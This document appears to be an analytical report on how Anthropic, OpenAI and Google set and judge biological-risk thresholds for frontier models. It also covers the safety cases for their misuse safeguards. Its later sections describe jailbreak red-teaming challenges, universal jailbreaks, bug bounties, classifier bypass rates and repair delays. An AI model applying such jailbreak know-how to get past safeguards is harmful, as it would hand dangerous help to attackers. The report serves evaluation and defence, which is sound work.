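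An open-weight release therefore depends entirely on the argument that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, or that it adds little to what attackers already have. That argument must also remain true as other people improve the model with further training and better tools. The same test results may justify the lower level for a closed model but not for an open one. For example, Anthropic could accept imprecise trials and a middling virology score for Sonnet 3.7 partly because it was building stronger filters and could have added them later. If it had planned to publish the weights, the same results would have been a strong reason to wait.

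Open weights let researchers study a model closely and let organisations run it without sending private data to a company. Releasing weights can't be undone, but this matters less if more capable open models soon appear, because attackers would switch to those. But this reasoning extends the marginal-risk argument to future models, and it gives each developer a reason to release now because it expects others to do so later.

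Google's framework allows the company to depart from its recommended security level if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. The framework gives no method for comparing the two. A company needs some exception like this to publish the weights of a capable model, but this one allows Google to do so without showing that the risk is low, as long as its case for the benefits is strong enough.

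### Models released without a published reason

Some developers have released models before publishing a determination, or without publishing one. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public but had not yet published a model card, the document it usually provides on a model's tests and limitations. At the Seoul summit the year before, Google had promised to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. A spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and a report was "forthcoming". Google had published biological test results by June, when Ho and Berg reviewed them, but people had been using the model for weeks by then.

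Chinese companies that release open-weight models have published much less about biological risk. The Future of Life Institute's comparison *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) lists no biological or chemical evaluation for DeepSeek's R1. This is consistent with what Ho and Berg found for DeepSeek and Alibaba a month earlier.

These companies may have run tests and kept the results private, so the lack of publications does not show that they ignored the risk. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company tested a model and found it safe, found something worrying, or never tested it. Other people can run their own tests on open-weight models, as Reflection did when it compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, but only once the weights are public, which is too late for the results to stop the release.

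## Why are the strongest models judged to fall short of the top threshold?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it also ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. Critics objected that Anthropic had not yet publicly defined ASL-4, so outsiders could not check what it was ruling out. A company can judge that a model lacks an ability before deciding which protections that ability would require. But leaving the protections undecided gives the company a reason to keep finding the ability absent, because finding it present would force the company to design them in a hurry. OpenAI later had to do this when Astra reached Critical for cyberattacks.

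Anthropic never specified the details of ASL-4. Under its 2026 policy, the highest biological threshold is CB-2, which covers novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of CB-2 in February, as did Claude Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. In February it argued that Opus 4.6 could not help a capable team. By June it accepted that Mythos 5 probably could, but argued that this was not enough to cross the threshold.

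### Claude Opus 4.6: too weak to help experts

In its February risk report, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet improve well-resourced actors' ability to produce novel weapons, or help novices enough for them to develop such weapons. Automated tests could no longer support this conclusion by themselves, because the model had outperformed human baselines on several of them. Anthropic based its judgment on trials in which experts checked what people had produced with the model for serious errors.

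Counting errors is a sensible way to judge a plan for a long project, where one mistake can ruin everything that follows. But error counts are better evidence of how much a model helps novices than of how much it helps the teams CB-2 describes. A well-funded team can employ people to find and correct the model's mistakes, so a flawed plan may still save the team a lot of work.

Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". This was a step higher than its rating for known weapons, even though it thought Opus 4.6 might well be able to help with those. Safeguards may explain part of the difference between the ratings. Filters already covered known weapons, while the only protection Anthropic listed for novel ones was continued monitoring of the model's capabilities. It said it might add filters for novel weapons later.

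### A new wording for CB-2

Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026, and its August risk report covered the change. The earlier test was whether a model could "significantly help" people make such weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new test is whether a model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier. Anthropic says in its policy that it hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time, and the new wording fits that aim. In notes to the threshold, Anthropic describes the kind of team it has in mind, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities. It also says the weapon must be able to cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

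That last note makes the threshold easier to cross in one respect. In February, Anthropic had described the threat as weapons that could do damage "far beyond" COVID-19, so a weapon on the same scale as the pandemic would not have qualified.

The change in the kind of help matters more, and it makes the threshold harder to cross. A model can help a team a great deal by reading the literature or checking calculations without replacing an expert the team could not otherwise recruit. Anthropic's June assessment of Mythos 5 describes a model of this kind, which can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel bioweapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Such a model would very likely help them significantly, so under the old wording Anthropic could probably have avoided a positive finding only by arguing that the resulting weapons would not be far worse than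 COVID-19.

The new text has a reasonable defence. Almost any good research assistant significantly helps a team of biologists, so the old wording might have covered every strong model without distinguishing between them. Whether a model can replace a specialist is also easier to test, because researchers can give it to generalists and compare their work with that of specialists. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. The worry is justified, because a weapons programme that already employs good scientists could benefit from working much faster without needing to substitute for any of them.

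The timing also gives grounds for suspicion, since Anthropic adopted the new text on 26 May and in June released a model that it placed near the threshold. Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model as having crossed it if the model looks dangerous but technically stays below. He would prefer them to honour thresholds even when a case seems not to count, because a commitment has little value if the company can revise it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

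### Mythos 5: near the border

Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Fable is for the general public, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and goes to selected users. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

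The strongest evidence for crossing the threshold came from a planning exercise on a defensive research problem. Six biologists with PhDs each worked for 16 hours with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists were specialists in the subject, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility.

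Six teams are too few to show that the generalists were better. If all the teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. But CB-2 concerns only whether the model can make up for missing expertise, and a result like this would be expected if it did. The result is also compatible with specialists having a real advantage that chance hid. Anthropic describes no teams working without the model, so nobody can tell how large the gap between the groups would have been without it.

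Red-teamers also called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. On an unpublished biological prediction and design task, it made better predictions than 90 percent of 57 highly skilled people, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than the best human's. In another test, earlier models did worse when testers gave them potentially misleading data, but Mythos 5 did not, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgment.

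Anthropic thought two weaknesses outweighed this evidence. The model reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to make designs too complicated. Its strategic judgment was also poor. It followed whatever approach the user proposed, sometimes carrying out plans whose flaws it had already identified, and it failed to account for how errors build up over a long project. In a separate trial, five teams of three planned harmful scenarios with the model's help. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one.

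Anthropic also gave two general reasons for discounting the strong results. The first was that, in its experience, AI systems do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, an effect it knows best from software engineering. The second was that getting the most out of a model requires substantial expertise in both science and language models. This second reason is good evidence that an ordinary user would gain less than the tests suggest, but it matters little for CB-2, because a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs already has scientific expertise and could hire people who know how to use a language model.

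The wording of the CB-2 threshold also fits two readings of how broad a model's expertise must be. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 does not replace "most forms" of world-class expertise, but CB-2 describes a project that would otherwise require recruiting one leading specialist. If the expertise a team lacks is in one of the few areas where the model may already be good enough, the team might not need the model to be equally good at everything else. Anthropic could reply that the threshold covers the whole process from design to deployment, and that a model with poor strategic judgment would fail somewhere in that process.

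Before the launch, Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. Reviewers might therefore have been impressed by some designs that would fail and dismissed others that would succeed.

Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty. It had also used "low" for Opus 4.6, although it thought that Opus 4.6 could not help expert teams and that the newer model probably could. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report raised the ratings for misalignment and known weapons, but none of the ratings went above "low".

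### Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 fell below CB-2, and it did so with less hesitation than it had for Mythos 5, although the new model was modestly more capable. It said Mythos 5.1 had not significantly improved on the two weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5 below the threshold, and it identified two more. The model almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misreported what a real study had found, which only a reader who knows the field would notice. It also gave unfounded estimates without warning and wrote plans that ignored practical limits such as the available staff. Better prompting and tools reduced some of these errors, but the model still lacked new ideas whatever the testers tried.

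The testing may have made the model look weaker than it was. Red-teamers used an earlier version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version than in the released one. Anthropic still considered the results relevant because it had seen similar weaknesses in the released model, but it said the problem modestly reduced its confidence.

The experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, no better than textbooks and a simple web search. Anthropic points out that no expert has yet given any of its models a 4. That is relevant to CB-2, but the ratings depend heavily on who gives them.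 In June, several reviewers had credited Mythos 5 with design help that "few people could provide on demand", though only within published knowledge. That wording is very similar to the scale's description of a 4.

Anthropic repeated the planning exercise in September, and ran a related one with different tasks for Mythos 5.2 in November.

| | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) | Mythos 5.2 (November) |
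|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists against generalists | Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team | Specialists slightly ahead, but graders could not reliably tell the groups apart | A specialist team wrote the highest-rated report |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed otherwise | 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, 72.5 on average | – | 15 working days without Mythos 5.2 |
| Participants who called the task impossible without the model | – | 7 of 9 | 13 of 16 on one task and 14 of 16 on another, within the 16 hours allowed |

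In September, the strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists with the model largely overcome their lack of expertise, while specialists keep a modest edge because they notice small technical problems. Anthropic agreed. This conclusion is awkward for a company that denies its model can substitute for specialists, although the exercise covered only planning, in one field.

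The September system card describes no trial like June's, which had five teams, but its conclusion still cites uplift trials as evidence that the model lacks new ideas, in nearly the same words as the June card. For the first time, some of Anthropic's own science fellows also red-teamed the model. The model contributed substantially to their designs, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible.

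The November results look more reassuring at first. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's statement that no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was poor at judging how new an idea was and which technical details mattered.

A score of 3 is hard to interpret without knowing what a leading specialist would score in the same 16 hours with no model. If specialists would also score 3, the task was too big for two days, and the low grades are not evidence about whether the model can replace them. The teams also reported significant operational problems that may have come from the product and its tools rather than the model's abilities. A determined team with more time could fix those problems.

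The estimates of time saved, 72.5 working days in June and 15 in November, are not comparable. The tasks were different, and the June graders imagined people working without any AI tools, while the November graders imagined them working without this particular model. A better comparison is with Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, which saved an estimated 8.4 working days in November. Mythos 5.2 saved nearly twice as much. The participants' statements also suggest that they relied heavily on the model, though people who have just finished a hard task with a tool may underestimate what they could have done without it. A task they call impossible in 16 hours without the model might also be possible in a month, and the longer period is more relevant to a weapons programme.

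### Wider safeguards without a crossed threshold

Although Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, it launched Fable 5 with new filters that restrict advanced biology research as well as requests related to known weapons. The filters at first blocked almost all biology, but Anthropic has since narrowed them. Vetted researchers can apply for access to Mythos 5's biological abilities.

Anthropic said it was concerned about the model's risks even though the model fell short of the threshold. Skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so a filter that covers only recognisable weapons requests would miss them. Anthropic also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes, which access to a frontier model could accelerate.

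A positive finding would have made little difference to these filters. Apart from advice to policymakers, Anthropic's plan for CB-2 requires only wider protections of the kind that Fable 5 already had. Anthropic says that when the matching protections are already in place, it may examine in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A company can add safeguards before it has proof that a model has crossed a threshold. Its staff then have less reason to resist a finding that the model has crossed it, if that finding would not bring new restrictions on the product. But the company can also remove safeguards that it chose to add. If a risk report describes those safeguards, the company's policy would require it only to disclose the change.

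Anthropic also seems to be using an unpublished threshold. It gave Mythos 5.1 the same wider safeguards as Mythos 5 but did not give them to Claude Opus 5, which it calls a weaker model. Yet Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as only modestly more capable than Opus 5 across its chemical and biological tests, and Opus 5 had been its best model on the biological design task until then. The threshold, which lies somewhere between Opus 5 and the Mythos models, determines whether the public can freely use a model for advanced biology, and it has affected users more than CB-2 has. Anthropic may have good reasons for placing it there, such as the red-teamers' opinions, but the policy does not describe it.

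The essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* starts from the same decision about Fable 5 and proposes adding published warning levels between the existing thresholds, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Outsiders could then predict when a company will add protections and notice when it does not. But developers would have to define and test more levels, and they already struggle to say whether a model has reached the current ones.

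The CB-2 judgment matters more for security, because Anthropic widened its filters but kept its existing ASL-3 security. It admits that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think that states were prioritising such attempts, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. If Anthropic had judged the model to be above CB-2, it would have had to discuss in its next risk report whether it met the stricter security standard it recommends to the industry for such models, though it would not have had to meet that standard. Based on its own account of the threat from states, it probably would not have met it.

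### Critics who agree with the conclusion

The outsiders who have examined the later decisions most closely support them. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2 and thinks such a small improvement is unlikely to have taken the model over the threshold. Outside reviewers who assessed the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 also thought that model was unlikely to have crossed it. They relied on what Anthropic chose to publish, so their agreement shows that the conclusion follows from the public evidence, but not that the evidence is complete.

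Both criticise how Anthropic reached its conclusion. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 say the decision depends too much on a few people's opinions. They estimate that some evaluations involved fewer than ten experts, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Those three gave ratings of 3, 3 and 0, so replacing one of them could completely change the overall result. More experts would make the average more reliable, but would not settle what an expert should count as replacing a specialist. The reviewers also warn that expert evaluations take so long that they may become impractical as models improve faster, and note that Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

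The reviewers also suspect that Anthropic gave the model too few resources on the automated design task. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a text allowance that would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic also ran a version with a much larger allowance, but it gave the model earlier attempts to learn from and is not comparable with the human results. The criticism of the method is fair, but a higher score would probably not have changed the decision, because Mythos 5.1 already matched the best people on this task and Anthropic regards such results as necessary but not sufficient for crossing CB-2.

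Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has not said what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over the threshold. He says the scores keep rising, and each time the company decides that they are not yet high enough. He compares this to slowly boiling a frog, and doubts that the method will give warning before a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

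The lack of a trigger is the most serious of these problems, because it makes the conclusion very hard to prove wrong. The wording adopted in May suggests an obvious trigger, which is that generalists with the model do about as well as specialists. They roughly did in June and September. Anthropic can fairly answer that a two-day planning exercise in one field is far from the whole process of developing a weapon. That answer would be more convincing if the company had said beforehand what the exercise could prove, or which further result it would accept. A trigger set in advance could turn out to be wrong, as Anthropic's early numerical limits for CB-1 sometimes did, but the company would then have to explain publicly why it was setting the result aside.

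The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological abilities before release, although it had given outside organisations access for some other risks, such as autonomy. Frontier Design Group helped run the planning exercise and independent specialists graded it, but Anthropic alone combined the test results into a verdict. When a decision rests on subjective ratings and the company admits to reduced confidence in them, a second opinion from someone who has seen the unpublished data would be more useful than another benchmark. Outside organisations have since begun reviewing some of Anthropic's risk reports in this way, though those reviews don't accompany each new model.

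### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution, which is below Critical. OpenAI was still unsure how much the model would help novices, and the four tests of laboratory knowledge it reported are mainly relevant to that question.

Doubt about whether a model helps novices is weak evidence that it falls below Critical, because that threshold concerns help to experts or a model that can do the work alone. An expert can supply the practical skill that a novice lacks and catch the model's mistakes, so a model might be of little use to a beginner and still transform an expert's work. The specialists who tested ChatGPT agent in 2025 thought that people with laboratory experience would gain the most from it. Evidence that a model is below Critical therefore has to come from tests with experts or from long tasks that the model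 does alone.

OpenAI has a reason to avoid a Critical finding, because one triggers a halt. But it declared the same model Critical for cyberattacks and accepted a delay, which is some reassurance. The evidence is harder to interpret in biology, because testers can watch a model break into a computer system but can't safely test whether its design for a new weapon works.

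## How do developers argue that the safeguards are strong enough?

Moving a model to a higher safeguard level only helps if the protections at that level work. Developers increasingly argue that they do by making a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard and distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse risks. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot do the dangerous thing (a rule-out). In a control case, the developer accepts that the model may be able to do it and argues that the safeguards will stop attackers from using that ability.

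A control case is harder to make, because the developer has to anticipate what attackers will try and the argument has to stay true after release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the work into five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute wants outsiders to gather or check some of the evidence, and recommends asking them to critique the final justification. It also sees value in publishing a version of the justification, redacted if necessary.

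### Anthropic's standard and its main assumption

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) accompanied the decision to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic's policy required protections that would make the model robust to "persistent attempts" at misuse. The company interpreted this as requiring it to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals obtain and use a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to close off every route or stop every attempt. It also declined to set a numerical target because it thought there were no solid real-world statistics to base one on.

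This is a lenient reading by the company that had to meet the standard, since an obstacle can be significant and still leave a lot of risk. Anthropic argues that when it wrote the requirement, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, so making them rare would remove the most obvious route to catastrophic misuse. Whether that is enough depends on how much help an attacker needs.

Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need sustained guidance, involving dozens of questions over weeks or months. The most serious failure is therefore what Anthropic calls a "highly effective universal jailbreak", a lasting technique that works for nearly every relevant question and leaves the model's answers about as good as before. A technique that soon stops working, or that yields vague and unreliable answers, would help an attacker much less. The assumption lets Anthropic aim for safeguards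 that fail rarely and briefly, rather than ones that never fail, which would be impossible.

Anthropic reached this view after consulting Deloitte, SecureBio and others, and it acknowledges some doubt. It keeps the details of its threat models internal, so outsiders cannot read the full reasoning behind the published assumption.

### The layers of protection and the evidence for them

Anthropic updated the argument in its February 2026 risk report, which described how most of the layers had worked in practice.

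| Protection | What it does | Later experience, as of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Still the main protection for ASL-2 models |
| Classifier guards | Block dangerous exchanges as they happen | Anthropic changed them repeatedly to make them stronger and cheaper |
| Offline monitoring | Looks for jailbreaks afterwards, using slower and more powerful classifiers | Anthropic gave it less priority because the results were hard to act on |
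| Vetting | Decides which users may work without classifier guards | Anthropic now exempts individuals within large organisations, not whole organisations |
| Bug bounty | Pays outsiders who report jailbreaks | The top reward rose from $26,000 to $45,000, and more than 100 people took part each month |
| Threat intelligence | Searches forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials | Contractors found no universal jailbreaks |
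| Rapid response | Repairs the guards once someone finds a weakness | Repairs took longer than Anthropic had hoped |
| Security safeguards | Make it hard to steal the model's weights | Anthropic thought theft would be very challenging for most attackers |

The argument depends most on the classifier guards. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to get an earlier guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the guards on the first question, only four obtained answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50 hours. In an earlier exercise, 405 invited participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's.

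These results show that breaking the safeguards took skill and persistence. But an attacker prepared to spend months on a weapon could spend 50 hours on a jailbreak. Most of these attackers would lack the skill, so the more realistic danger is that a skilled hobbyist finds a technique and publishes it. Anthropic therefore concentrates on public jailbreaks and relies on the bounty to give skilled people a reason to report what they find.

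Anthropic also points out that the classifiers it released were smaller than the ones in the challenge and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. Both changes could have made them weaker. In automated tests, the new version blocked 98.3 percent of a set of earlier successful attacks, compared with 93.1 percent for a previous version that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. The result is reassuring about known techniques, but a determined attacker would look for new ones.

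Later tests of a newer system addressed part of this gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack drew out answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic and needed one-fortieth of the computing power of the baseline. These figures also matter for safety, because accurate safeguards that need little computing power are easier to keep running on every conversation. Anthropic still says in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which introduces the work, that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

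Anthropic's second line of evidence concerns what an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak. Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific training, but no experience in biology, two to three days to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a jailbreak that an expert had developed. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, whose scores were similar. The jailbreak seems to have damaged the model's answers so badly that they were of little use. However, a trial with eight people in each group could have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that all jailbreaks do the same damage.

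Anthropic also tested how quickly it could repair its safeguards. It trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of a red-teaming exercise, then tested it on attacks from the second half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11 percent to about 0.5 percent, but the new classifier also blocked 21.5 percent of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9 percent. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected simple repairs to take one to ten days, and repairs to a fundamental weakness to take weeks or months.

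### The forecast and what happened next

From this evidence, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or at most 37 to 73 days a year. The forecast does not distinguish between consecutive and scattered days, although two unbroken weeks of access would probably help an attacker more than fourteen separate days.

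The safeguards did better than forecast. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no public universal jailbreak since it launched them in May 2025. This is fairly strong evidence, because Anthropic defines a public jailbreak as one that a simple internet search would find. The threat-intelligence reports also showed no private jailbreaks, but this is weaker evidence, because Anthropic says it could not tell whether none existed or its contractors had failed to get into the places where people share them.

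Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that bug bounty participants and outside red-teamers found. It was still working on the most recent one when it published the report, which does not say how long the repairs took. These delays did not count against the forecast, which covers only public jailbreaks, but Anthropic had given fast repair as one of its reasons for making the forecast.

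The delays also affect the argument about private jailbreaks. In 2025 Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would find a highly effective jailbreak alone, because the attacker would have to find it well before the many people looking for weaknesses to report or publish. By February 2026 it called such a discovery "plausible" and relied more on other observations. Extensive testing had found few universal jailbreaks, most of which seemed to make the model's answers worse, and a fix for one often blocks others. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the risk is small, but they support a weaker claim than the one Anthropic made in 2025.

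Anthropic exempts some users from its classifier guards because the guards would block their legitimate work. In February 2026, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people also had them. Anthropic also offered unguarded models on classified US government networks to as many cleared users as it could serve. It judged misuse through an exemption "unlikely, though not implausible", and expected to grant more exemptions. Red-teaming the classifiers doesn't show that the safeguards are strong enough for these users, so the argument depends on whether Anthropic vets them well and whether they keep their accounts secure.

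The argument also depends on the safeguards running everywhere they should. Anthropic checked this by sending identical test prompts through its own service and two cloud platforms, but it overlooked the systems its contractors used. The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" after discovering the gap.

### If short exchanges are enough

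Anthropic accepts that a non-expert might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. It says the safeguards would still reduce the risk in that case, because they also block brief dangerous requests, but that it would have less confidence in them.

The effect on the argument would be larger than that suggests. A forecast that allows a serious public jailbreak on one day in five would no longer be reassuring, and a repair that took a week could come too late. Banning users would also help less if they already had what they needed. Anthropic would have to show that the guards almost never fail, even briefly, and its evidence does not show this.

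The evidence on this assumption is mixed. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, most novices failed even with eight weeks of access to AI models, so a single session with a model of that generation would probably not have been enough. But in Anthropic's own planning trials, about two days with Claude greatly improved people's plans. Anthropic treated such results as a possible sign of danger when it set the safeguard level, so it cannot easily dismiss two days of access when it assesses the safeguards. It can correctly reply that a plan is far from a weapon, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that some failures in the laboratory began with bad advice about an early choice, which a better model might get right in one conversation.

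Better models may also weaken the assumption by doing more in each exchange, so that an attacker might need fewer exchanges. OpenAI reported that SecureBio's virologists, who tested ChatGPT agent in 2025, found it better than earlier models at handling complex, multi-part requests in a single interaction. Anthropic promised to watch for changes in how long an attacker would need access, but did not say what finding would lead it to abandon the assumption.

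### OpenAI's case for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI also assumes that an attacker would have to probe the model for weeks or months. It trained ChatGPT agent to refuse dangerous requests and added two automated checks that cover all of the product's traffic. A fast filter picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the content is dangerous. Staff and automated systems look for users who seek such content, ban them, and may report extreme cases to the police. OpenAI also runs a bug bounty and has a team that fixes weaknesses.

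OpenAI puts more weight than Anthropic on catching the person misusing the model. It argues that if dangerous help gets through, it will detect the misuse and respond before severe harm occurs. This argument depends as much as Anthropic's on the attack being slow. OpenAI tested the process on two days of red-teaming traffic, and its staff reviewed and banned all the active red-teamers. However, the red-teamers were deliberately asking for dangerous material, and a patient attacker with a plausible cover story would be harder to recognise.

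OpenAI published results for each layer:

| Layer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% safe responses, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini |
| Fast filter | Conversations resembling ordinary traffic | Caught 96% of biology content |
| Reasoning model | Deliberately difficult examples, including past failures | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content |

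Readers cannot combine these figures into an overall failure rate. The tests used different material, and a request that gets past one layer may be more likely than average to get past the next.

Tests of the whole system are therefore more informative. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI fixed each problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to non-public details of the safeguards, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. OpenAI says it patched all seven, but the institute had not yet tested the updated system when OpenAI published its results. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the product and found three partial weaknesses. It thought the safeguards relied too heavily on one kind of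 monitoring, but found the agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

OpenAI claims that, with the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it studied. Later in the same document, it takes a weaker position, which its evidence supports. It accepts that someone may discover a new universal jailbreak after release, but expects this to be difficult and expects to respond in time. OpenAI also cites its experiment with novices as a sign that people could not assemble dangerous knowledge from many harmless-looking answers, but the experiment used one-hour quizzes and did not test weeks of persistent questioning. OpenAI did not forecast how often jailbreaks would be available, which makes its argument harder to judge by what happened later.

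### Google DeepMind's requirement

Google's April 2026 framework also requires Google DeepMind to prepare a safety case for a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level. The safety case supplements an assessment of the risk that remains after mitigation. If Google makes a material change to the safety case, its governance body reviews it again. A model that reaches only the lower Tracked Capability Level needs the risk assessment but no safety case.

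Google says the assessment could consider factors such as how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, whether the model's abilities might improve after testing, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. Attempted misuse is becoming easier to study. For example, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted over the previous months.

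Google's requirement is firmer than Anthropic's in one way, because general release must wait until the governance body accepts the case. But Google does not specify how much evidence is enough, and it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve subjective judgment. The requirement also applies only after Google decides a model has reached the critical level, so it did not cover Gemini 3 Pro.

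### What a fuller safety case contains

None of the three companies has published a case that derives a numerical estimate of harm from test results. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows what one might look like for a hypothetical developer. Its authors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, and the example builds on the institute's five steps.

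The developer first sets a threshold, the largest amount of expected harm it will accept. It then has to defend three claims: that the model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route, that the safeguards and response policies keep the risk from that route below the threshold, and that the safeguards will remain in place for as long as the model is available. Before making the last claim, the developer has to check every way of reaching the model, which should uncover problems like Anthropic's oversight with its contractors.

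To test the safeguards, specialists write a set of requests representing what an attacker would need. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how long each success takes and how useful the answer is compared with an unguarded model's. The red-teamers should be more skilled than the expected attackers, earn large rewards for success and own no shares in the company. The developer can measure the effect of account bans separately and add the delay they would cause an attacker.

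The developer then converts these times into risk. For a given situation, the expected yearly harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the probability of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the harm the model adds, which must stay below the threshold.

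In this calculation, safeguards work by delaying attackers. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded model would reach a certain chance of success after 60 days, and getting around the safeguards would take another 90 days. The attacker would then need 150 days to reach the same chance, and anyone who gave up sooner would never reach it. The benefit therefore depends heavily on f(t), which describes how long attackers keep trying, and there is very little data on this. If most attackers would persist for a year, a 90-day delay would achieve much less.

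Clymer and colleagues also use the model to work out how quickly a developer must respond when safeguards fail. When they simulate a sudden, complete failure with illustrative inputs, the risk takes three months to rise above the threshold, so a developer that always fixes the problem or restricts access within one month would respond in time. A month would be far too slow if an attacker could cause large-scale harm within days. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to make a case against such fast threats, and say this kind of argument is hard to justify where a small number of requests is enough to cause such harm.

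Anthropic says that repairs took longer than it had hoped, but it has published neither the repair times nor the longest delay for which its argument would still hold. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the delay was trivial or serious. OpenAI has not published a maximum acceptable delay either.

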